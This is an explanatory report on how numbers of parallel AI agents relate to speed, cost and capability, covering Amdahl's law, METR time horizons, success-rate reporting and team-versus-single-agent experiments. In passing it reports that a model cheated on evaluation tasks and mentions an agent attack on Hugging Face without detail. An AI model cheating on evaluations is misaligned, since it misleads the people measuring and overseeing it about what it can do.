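Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be divided among agents, so f is 0.95. Ten agents need 5 hours for the indivisible part and 9.5 for the rest, which makes them 6.9 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents need just over 5 hours in total, which makes them 19.6 times as fast. The number in the headline is then 100 times larger than it would be for ten agents, but the speed is less than three times greater. Adding more agents can never make the speedup exceed 20, because the indivisible part still takes 5 hours.

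Amdahl's law can also be used to estimate how much of a task is divisible, given the number of agents and the speedup. Kimi K2.5's makers advertised up to 100 subagents and a speedup of up to 4.5 times. If both figures came from the same task, about 79 per cent of that task was divisible. This estimate is rough because it counts any time the agents spent on coordination as indivisible work.

In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, replied that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. In many of these, the divisible part grows while the rest stays about the same. If the firm had 1,000 agents for 100 hours, it might take on a job with 5 hours of indivisible work and 95,000 hours of divisible work. One agent would need 95,005 hours, so the speedup is 950. Amdahl's law still holds, but f for this larger job is very close to 1.

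Gustafson's point helps explain why companies choose projects such as whole browsers to demonstrate large numbers of agents. But his point holds only if the part of the work that cannot be divided stays small. When 1,000 agents produce 1,000 times as many changes, the work of fitting those changes together may grow too. At Cursor, 20 agents that shared one task file were only as productive as two or three.

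Dividing a job among many agents need not use many more tokens than giving it to one, because the total amount of work is about the same. The extra tokens go mainly to preparation. If each agent has to read 50,000 tokens of background before it starts, 1,000 agents read 50 million tokens in total. Agents that also have to coordinate may be less efficient still. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) reports Toby Ord's estimate that running ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving a single agent three to five times the tokens. Repeated sampling uses more tokens than dividing a job, since 100 attempts at one task use about 100 times as many as one attempt.

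### The critical path

Amdahl's law treats a job as one part that divides perfectly and one that doesn't divide at all. In practice a job has many steps, and some can only begin when others are done. Suppose a small program takes an hour to design, its three parts take three, two and two hours to write, and the finished program takes an hour to test. One agent would take nine hours. Three agents would take five, because the design, the longest part and the testing have to follow one another. This longest chain of dependent steps is called the critical path. A hundred agents would also take five hours, unless someone found a way to divide the three-hour part.

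Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates agents on much larger graphs of this kind. Each graph represents a search for a better way to train an AI model, in which each step is a variation on earlier ones and can start only when those are finished. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. If every step took one unit of time, one agent would need 723 units and unlimited agents would need 17, so the speedup could not exceed 43. The real limit in Chai's graphs is lower, because a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as the first step and most steps are in the quicker upper layers. A thousand agents would outnumber the steps, and most of them would be idle throughout the search.

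Chai scores each search by the share of steps finished and by the best result found. More agents can quickly raise the share of steps finished by working through the wide upper layers, but the best result usually comes late. Chai based the shape of the graphs on two real searches, where the best recipe lay more than 90 per cent of the way down. Agents cannot jump to that depth, because each layer builds on results from the layers above.

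A firm could also run several complete searches that start in different directions. On Chai's scale, the best recipe in a typical graph is worth about 0.83, and about one graph in six contains a recipe worth at least 0.95. By the formula for pass@k, ten separate searches would have about an 84 per cent chance of including at least one such graph. But the firm would pay for ten searches, and each would still have to go through all its layers.

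The simulation is useful for thinking about speed but has little to do with difficulty. Chai's agents complete any step they start if they have enough time, whereas real agents may get stuck on a step that the model cannot do. Two searches for training recipes are also a narrow basis for predicting the shape of other work, which can range from a folder of dates, with a single layer, to an argument in which each lemma needs the one before, which is hardly wider than a single chain.

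### What readers can infer from the number alone

N agents splitting a fixed job can finish it at most N times as fast as one agent doing the same steps at the same pace. The speedup can be much smaller if many steps must be done in order, and a long enough chain of such steps can limit even 1,000 agents to finishing twice as fast. The hours the work took are more informative about speed than the number of agents, especially alongside an estimate of how long one agent would have needed.

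The number of agents is also a poor guide to cost, because some agents run much longer than others. A hundred agents that each edit one file may use fewer tokens than one that works on a proof for a week.

A success among N separate attempts puts a rough lower limit on p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If p were below about 1 in 20N, the chance of any success at all would be less than 5 per cent. For 10,000 attempts, p is therefore probably at least 1 in 200,000. But N puts no upper limit on p, because the announcement would be just as true if all 10,000 agents had succeeded. The number of successes would narrow the range, provided that a reliable verifier had checked them. Even then, p describes only how often one model succeeds at one task. Readers also need to know how hard the task is, because a p of 3 per cent is impressive on a puzzle that takes an expert a week but poor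 on a folder of dates. This arithmetic does not apply directly to OpenAI's 10,000 agents, which could read each other's messages and so were not making separate attempts.

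## How is the difficulty of a task measured?

Evaluators usually judge a task's difficulty against human performance. They may time a skilled person on the task, ask whether a client would accept the result in place of a professional's, or check whether experts have tried the problem and failed. These comparisons don't include the number of agents, but a firm can still raise its score by running many attempts and keeping the best.

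### How a time horizon works

METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed the attack on Hugging Face, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

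An agent then attempts each task six times, in separate runs with limits on tokens and time. The roughly 1,000 runs per model are used only to estimate how often a single run succeeds.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 per cent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

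probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80 per cent.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task. A firm that needs the model to succeed four times in five should therefore give it tasks of 25 minutes or less, which is under a fifth of the headline 50% horizon.

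A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem therefore don't measure how hard it was.

METR also excludes jobs that split easily into independent pieces. It would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times", because many people could share them out. By the same rule, the firm's folder of dates is a ten-minute task. Adding more files would create work for more agents without making the task longer. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

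An evaluator could make a horizon look much longer by allowing repeated attempts. Suppose GPT-5 had ten tries at each task and passed if any of them succeeded. Each try would then need only a 6.7 per cent chance of success to give GPT-5 a 50 per cent chance of passing. If all tries at tasks of the same length were equally likely to succeed, the 50% horizon would rise to nearly 60 hours.

The real gain would be much smaller. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Counting the best of ten runs would turn most of the mixed results into successes, so the success rate on these tasks would rise from about a half to about two thirds. But a horizon measured this way would still not be comparable with one from single runs.

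### The latest horizons and their error bars

In early 2026, time horizons grew faster than METR could measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap too much to show which model was better.

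The intervals were this wide because METR had few long tasks. Metavert reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. A model that solves three of five tasks has a success rate of 60 per cent, and one more lucky success raises it to 80. The problem also affected shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most for leading models, and points out that one or two extra successes there could noticeably lengthen a horizon.

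METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when it published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. The one-week figure is rough. METR (2026) estimated in March that the limited set of tasks often left its horizons uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. With that much uncertainty, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 20 and 80 hours.

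The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up after a long struggle and can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But METR thinks its timings are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, because its testers are unfamiliar with it. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

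A longer time horizon doesn't always mean a proportionate gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Results also depend on how evaluators score runs in which a model cheats. METR (2026) found that this scoring made a large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

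### Success on work that employees hand over

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks that its own staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

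The type of task seems to matter more than its length. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a 75 per cent failure rate. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, so the type of work may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that a success rate for "two-hour tasks" depends heavily on which tasks a firm includes.

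The mix of tasks can change over time. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, the figures understate the progress. If they learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the rest, part of the rise from 23 to 46 per cent came from the researchers choosing tasks better.

The hours in these figures estimate human effort, but reports can make them sound like the agents' running time. For example, The Rundown AI wrote of "successful tasks lasting four to eight hours" when describing an earlier OpenAI report. Running time, like the number of agents, measures how much work went in. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times as much agent running time produced 3.1 times as much science.

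A success rate can depend heavily on whether it includes tasks done with human help. eWeek reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report. If agents finish 30 of 100 tasks alone and another 40 with help, the success rate is 30 per cent if only unaided work counts and 70 per cent if helped work counts too. Leaving out unclear results also changes the rate, and The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September charts did so. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones raises the success rate from 40 to 50 per cent.

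Parallel attempts can also raise the success rate. If an employee gives the same task to five agents and uses the one good result, the success rate is 100% counted by task but 20% counted by run. A firm that publishes the rate by task should also say how many runs it allowed for each task.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons measured by tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He estimates that, for the same models, the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

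The size of this gap is doubtful. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on a general index of AI capability, rather than using horizons METR had measured. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 of every 100 tasks were impossible, an agent that completed 79 of the other 85 would still fall short of 80%. But the direction of the gap is well supported. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

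### Work that a client would accept

Some tasks have no answer that a program can check, so evaluators have to compare an agent's work with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this with 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as animations, architectural designs and games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human judges decide whether each agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

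In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which lets the model use more tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

Repeated attempts are unlikely to explain this rise. The best agent of 2025 would have needed about 21 attempts at each project to reach 41.3 per cent if every project had been equally hard for it. Because projects differ in difficulty, the real number would probably be far larger. Someone would also have to pick out a good version of each project by eye. Larger token budgets and better harnesses may account for part of the rise, but the newer models must also be much better at the work.

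The 41.3 per cent figure does not mean that the model could do 41.3 per cent of an office job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The results may differ because a freelance project comes with instructions written for an outsider, while an employee draws on months of earlier conversations and decisions.

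Models are also weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. But models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A firm could ask 100 agents for 100 designs, but an expert would have to read them all and might find no good ones.

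### Problems that defeated experts

METR's timings come from people who finished the task, so its usual method can't estimate how long an unsolved problem would take. For such a problem, the best evidence of difficulty is a record of who tried, for how long and with what tools. That evidence is very strong for the Navier–Stokes problem, since leading mathematicians had worked on it for decades and the prize gave them another reason to try. How long a problem has been open is much weaker evidence on its own, since a question may stay open for 50 years because hardly anyone read the paper that posed it.

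Running agents on many problems at once makes it easy to report only the successes. Suppose a company tries 500 open problems and announces the five that its agents solved. The success rate is 1 per cent, and those five were probably among the easiest, but a reader who hears only about them might expect the model to solve the next open problem too. OpenAI moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem from other problems, so readers would learn more from its success if they also knew how many problems its agents had failed to solve.

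### What a score needs beside it

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues showed that a score can be misleading without its cost. They compared elaborate agents with very simple methods on a standard set of short programming exercises. One simple method asked a model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests supplied with the exercise, and made the model's output slightly more random each time. This did about as well as the elaborate agents, one of which, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators should report cost beside accuracy, and that developers should compare their agents with simple retries before crediting the agents' design for their scores.

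The models in that study are now obsolete, but its advice still applies, and some evaluators follow it. Kapoor and others later set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which shows each agent's running cost alongside its accuracy. *CUA-SWE*, the test of game tasks, gives separate results for one, two and three attempts.

An agent that starts 50 subagents has still made only one attempt, so a test that limits attempts also needs a token limit that covers the subagents. If that limit is too low, a capable model will run out of tokens and look weak. METR checks for this after its runs. Real work often has no fixed limit, and a success rate is then a poor guide to cost. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

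The harness can also change the same model's score. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, by changing two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other compressed older parts of the conversation. If a company compares the score of its new team of agents with an old score for a single agent, some of the improvement may come from settings like these.

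## Does a team of agents beat a single agent with the same computing budget?

A team of agents can beat a single agent with the same computing budget, but the result depends heavily on the task. Experiments that give the team and the single agent the same total computing are called matched-budget comparisons. In one large experiment of this kind, teams did up to 81 per cent better than single agents on financial research and up to 70 per cent worse on planning.

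Unless computing budgets are matched, a larger team usually uses more tokens. If a lead agent with four subagents uses a million tokens per task and solves more tasks than a single agent using 200,000, the single agent might have done just as well with a million.

Anthropic found that token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, but this correlation doesn't show that one agent could have used the same number of tokens as effectively as a team.

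### The cost of splitting a budget

Suppose a single agent has a million tokens for a job, a team of ten shares the same budget equally, and every agent must first read 50,000 tokens of background. The single agent has 950,000 tokens left for the job. Each member of the team starts with 100,000 and has 50,000 left after reading the background. If each member also reads a 2,000-token report from each of the nine others, it has 32,000 left. The whole team then has 320,000 tokens for the job, about a third of what the single agent has. A team of 20 would use its entire budget reading the background.

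A team can make up for this if its members explore different leads or catch each other's mistakes. The single agent may also use its 950,000 tokens badly, since models often give better results with fewer than 200,000 tokens in the context window.

Whether two budgets are equal depends on whether the tester counts tokens, money or time. Cursor runs its planner agents on the smartest models and generally uses faster, less expensive ones for its workers, so its team could use more tokens than a single agent on the best model and still cost less. A team can also finish sooner than a single agent that uses the same number of tokens, because its agents can run in parallel.

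### Large gains and large losses

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave single agents and teams the same instructions and tools.

The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with up to four agents. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the harness joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, all the members exchange messages over several rounds. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and checks the results. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its members can message each other.

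The table shows the average success rate of single agents on each benchmark, and how far above or below it the best and worst kinds of team scored. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent counts as a gain of 80.8 per cent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
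| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on many websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

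Financial research is easy to divide among agents. A single agent searched for news about a merger, then looked at company filings, and ran out of steps before it had covered much of the subject. In a centralised team, one agent researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the merger's effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator combined their findings.

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes an instant and every agent can see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages, though the task needed almost no discussion.

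Some of the smaller differences mean little. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, because those tests are expensive to run. The 1.7 per cent gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to about one extra success in 160 attempts. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent, but the results varied so much that a firm can learn very little about its own task from that average.

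The budgets were equal only in the maximum number of steps, and Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps than a single agent. By their estimate, the teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents, perhaps because a single agent often finished before it reached its limit. The teams' losses are more convincing because they did worse despite using more tokens, but their gain on financial research is less convincing, since centralised teams used nearly four times as many tokens overall.

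### The 45 per cent threshold

A team has less to add if a single agent already succeeds most of the time. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results in which the effect of adding agents depends on the single agent's success rate. If P is that success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below its average, the effect is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

This is zero when P is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. The model predicts that extra agents help below that point and hurt above it.

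The threshold is only approximate, because the 0.040 in the formula is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On SWE-bench Verified, single agents solved 52.2 per cent and every kind of team did worse, which fits the rule. Two other results do not fit. On Workbench, single agents succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and decentralised teams did better. On financial research, OpenAI's models scored 46.5 per cent alone, just above the threshold, and 79 per cent in centralised teams. How well a task can be divided therefore seems to matter more than whether a single agent scores above 45 per cent.

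The full statistical model also includes measures such as the number of tools and the overhead of coordination. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results that the researchers had held back when fitting it. It was better at predicting which arrangement would do best, and was right for 87 per cent of the held-back configurations. A rule based only on the AI model's capability would have been right for 54 per cent, and guessing for 20 per cent.

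If the threshold holds for newer models, teams will stop helping on more and more tasks as single agents improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore titled the journal version of their paper *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Whether a team helps also depends on the task, so a new model may do well enough alone on last year's benchmark not to need a team but still benefit from one on harder work.

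### How errors spread in a team

An agent that receives a wrong answer from another agent may build on it. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. They attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which can reject a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

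The amplification figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often, as the first figure might suggest, because single agents already failed on about 53 per cent of tasks. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figures no longer helped to predict success.

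Each agent in the independent teams also had only a share of the steps, and the harness joined their outputs without a vote or a test. A firm doing repeated sampling with a good verifier would instead keep a correct answer and discard the rest, so the 70 per cent loss in PlanCraft is not evidence against making many separate attempts.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when researchers paired them to share work. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, attributes the drop to a lack of social intelligence rather than a lack of coding skill. A pair would normally use more tokens than one agent, so a smaller budget is unlikely to explain the drop.

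### Votes, debates and mixtures

When a question has one short answer, a firm can use a larger computing budget without teamwork by asking the same model many times and taking the most common answer. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compares this vote with two kinds of team. In a debate, several agents answer, read each other's answers and revise their own before a vote. In a mixture of agents, several copies of a model propose answers, further layers of copies combine the proposals, and a final copy writes the answer.

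The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. They measured computing by the estimated time needed to do the calculations and move data in memory. The model scored 64.3 per cent with one attempt at each question. With up to about 20 times as much computing, it scored 68.7 per cent with voting, 70.0 with debate and 71.4 with the mixture. At comparable budgets, the two kinds of team, debate and the mixture, beat voting by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points respectively.

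The mixture scored 7.1 points higher than a single attempt, but voting alone added 4.4 points. The remaining 2.7 points are somewhat uncertain, since a score of about 70 per cent on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. The differences between methods are probably more precise than that because every method answered the same questions, but the 1.3 points for debate could still be largely luck.

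Larger teams were not always better. Debates improved with up to four agents and got worse with more, while the mixture was still improving at the largest size tested, which had five copies in each layer that proposed or combined answers. Extra time also didn't help a single agent when the method was poor. A model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once. A fair test therefore has to give the single agent a good way to use its computing budget, or the comparison will favour the team.

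Extra computing helped most on hard questions, which the researchers defined as those the model answered correctly less than a quarter of the time. On these, the average score rose from 8.4 per cent to 17.4 per cent with 15 to 20 times the computing of one attempt. That average covers all the methods, including voting, so the gain was not due to teamwork alone.

These questions required neither tools nor a long series of actions. Kim and colleagues argue that teams often look better on such tests than on work in which agents must act, observe the results and adjust. Voting can cancel out different mistakes, but an early mistake in a long task can spoil every later step.

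### Better coordination at the same cost

The design of a team can matter more than its size. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ScaleMAS, a system in which agents never message each other directly. Each agent publishes short notes on finished work in a shared store and lists the earlier notes it used. Other agents can search the store, but a search returns only a few notes, ranked by relevance and by how often later notes cite them. An agent in a group of 100 therefore reads no more per search than one in a group of five.

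On BrowseComp-Plus, a system with eight agents outperformed one with sixteen, though both used about 20 million tokens per question. The eight ScaleMAS agents, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, answered 60.0 per cent of the questions correctly. The sixteen agents in DeLM, a rival system in which every agent reads the whole shared record, answered 26.0 per cent correctly.

This contest was between two teams, so it doesn't show that either beats a single agent. But one agent with good software, a private ScaleMAS store, scored 38.1 per cent, which was better than the 16 agents in the rival system. Debate also did badly, as its accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 per cent when the number of agents went from two to 16, while its token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question.

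Qi and colleagues also tested agents that worked separately. With Claude-5-Sonnet and about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8 per cent and four separate agents scored 72.0. On SWE-bench Verified, four ScaleMAS agents running on the small Qwen model solved 80.0 per cent of the issues, as did eight separate agents using nearly twice as many tokens. This is good evidence that a well-designed team can beat agents working separately in parallel. It is weaker evidence on how a team compares with a single agent that uses the whole budget, because the single agents in these tests stopped once they had an answer, even if they had used few tokens.

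To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers kept the number of agents at four and changed what the agents could read. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents with a shared store scored 55.1 per cent, agents with private stores of only their own notes scored 46.8, and agents with no store scored 38.0. About half of the gain over agents with no store came from reading each other's work, and the other half came from giving each agent a searchable store of its own notes. All three versions used four agents, so a press report that gave only the number of agents would not distinguish them.

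The agents sometimes built on each other's findings. With two agents, 9 per cent of the correct answers relied on a document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened. The share rose to 24 per cent with eight agents.

The researchers also ran groups of up to 128 agents. On a set of theorems to prove in Lean, most of the improvement came with the first 16 agents, and success then levelled off just below 60 per cent. Results kept improving beyond 16 agents when the task was to find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation. Sixteen agents found 29.4 per cent of them, and 128 found 50.9 per cent.

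The second test suits large groups unusually well. The documentation had 160 passages, so the largest group had nearly one agent per passage, and the scoring did not penalise false reports. Finding contradictions mostly requires covering enough of the text, whereas 128 copies of a model may all get stuck at the same point in a proof.

### What ten times as many agents is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate Clark reports, treats a swarm as a way to use more computing on a task. In his post *Swarm Scaling*, he estimates that using ten times as many agents is equivalent to giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens.

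Suppose N agents, each using as many tokens as the original agent, perform as well as one agent using N^λ times as many tokens. If λ were 1, ten agents would match one agent using ten times the tokens. On Ord's figures, 10^λ is between 3 and 5, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ord also gives an example in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so 4^λ is about 2 and λ is about 0.5.

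The table extends the pattern to larger groups. The last column shows the budget a single agent would need to match the swarm, as a share of the tokens the swarm uses.

| Agents | Worth, in multiples of one agent's tokens | Share of the swarm's tokens that one agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 30% to 50% |
| 100 | 9 to 25 | 9% to 25% |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 | 2.7% to 12.5% |

If the pattern holds that far, the 1,000 agents in a headline would do about as much useful computing as one agent with 27 to 125 times the tokens. Even those multiples overstate the gain in ability, because each extra token helps a single agent less than the one before. Suppose a single agent's score rises by 10 points each time its tokens increase tenfold. Giving it 1,000 times the tokens would add 30 points, but using a swarm of 1,000 agents would add only about 14 to 21.

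Economists call a similar pattern among human researchers the "stepping on toes" effect. When two teams working on the same problem discover the same thing, they produce only one discovery. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that the losses could become even steeper than a fixed λ implies. With a fixed λ, a firm can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough agents. But no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test one improvement before they could design the next. If research has a similar speed limit, 1,000 agents could be worth much less than 27 times one agent's tokens.

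Large swarms might do better than Ord's figures suggest. When a single agent fills its context window, the harness has to replace older text with a summary, and the agent loses detail. Ord says in a forum comment that the usual data don't reach the limits of modern context windows, such as the million tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond those limits, a single agent probably gains less from each extra token, and a swarm may become competitive. But agents in a swarm also have to rely on summaries of each other's work, so Ord is unsure how large the effect would be.

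### Speed or ability?

If four agents can match one agent while each uses half as many tokens, they use twice as many tokens in total but can in theory finish in half the time. Ord considers this speed the most important reason to use a swarm.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also argues that parallel agents are useful mainly for speed. He writes that the gains on harder problems "often diminish incredibly quickly" and may stop altogether. He thinks even millions of copies of today's models are unlikely to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing the work. He admits that the experimental data are thinner than he would like and expects to revise his estimate.

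Naam also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence for his view than controlled tests are, because the supply of chips, rather than the agents, may limit the number of experiments, and a researcher could use more tokens to plan better experiments without running many more. The levelling off that Qi and colleagues found on mathematical proofs supports him more directly, although it comes from one small model.

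In practice, a large gain in speed can look like a gain in ability. Suppose 1,000 agents solve a problem in four days. If they accomplish as much as one agent would with 27 to 125 times the tokens each of them used, a single agent working at the same pace would need about three and a half to 16 months. The firm may not wait that long, and the agent may lose track of the work. To the firm, the team has solved a problem that a single agent could not, even if the model was capable of every step.

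Naam's argument applies to copies of a given model and puts no limit on what better models can do. The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog Noahpinion, makes this point in his introduction and is not sure how much limits on swarms matter while the models keep improving so quickly.

Clark thinks the returns to larger swarms could rise as developers learn to make agents coordinate. He replies to Ord that agents can already achieve more together than the sum of what each could achieve alone, and cites the attack on Hugging Face. No one has published a test of how far a single agent with the same number of tokens would have got in that attack, so the example shows that agents can cooperate but not that cooperation made them more capable.

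The ScaleMAS experiments are better evidence for Clark's view, because changing how agents shared their work more than doubled the score at about the same cost. If such improvements continue, λ will increase. But λ would have to exceed 1 for ten agents to outperform a single agent with ten times the tokens.

Trammell calls the methods that let agents work together "parallelization technology", and thinks the crucial question is how quickly it improves compared with how quickly the number of agents grows. Copies of a model are easy to bring into a project, since they can start with the same information and share their records instantly. But they tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same research problem for a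 fixed time, and recording the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far that point can move.

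## What did the number of agents contribute in large software and mathematics projects?

In the best-known large projects of 2026, running many agents mainly saved time. It is much harder to show that using more agents let a model do something it otherwise could not, because the model, the computing budget and the human help usually changed along with the number of agents. Three projects are documented in enough detail to separate some of these causes: Cursor's web browser, Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

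### Two browsers

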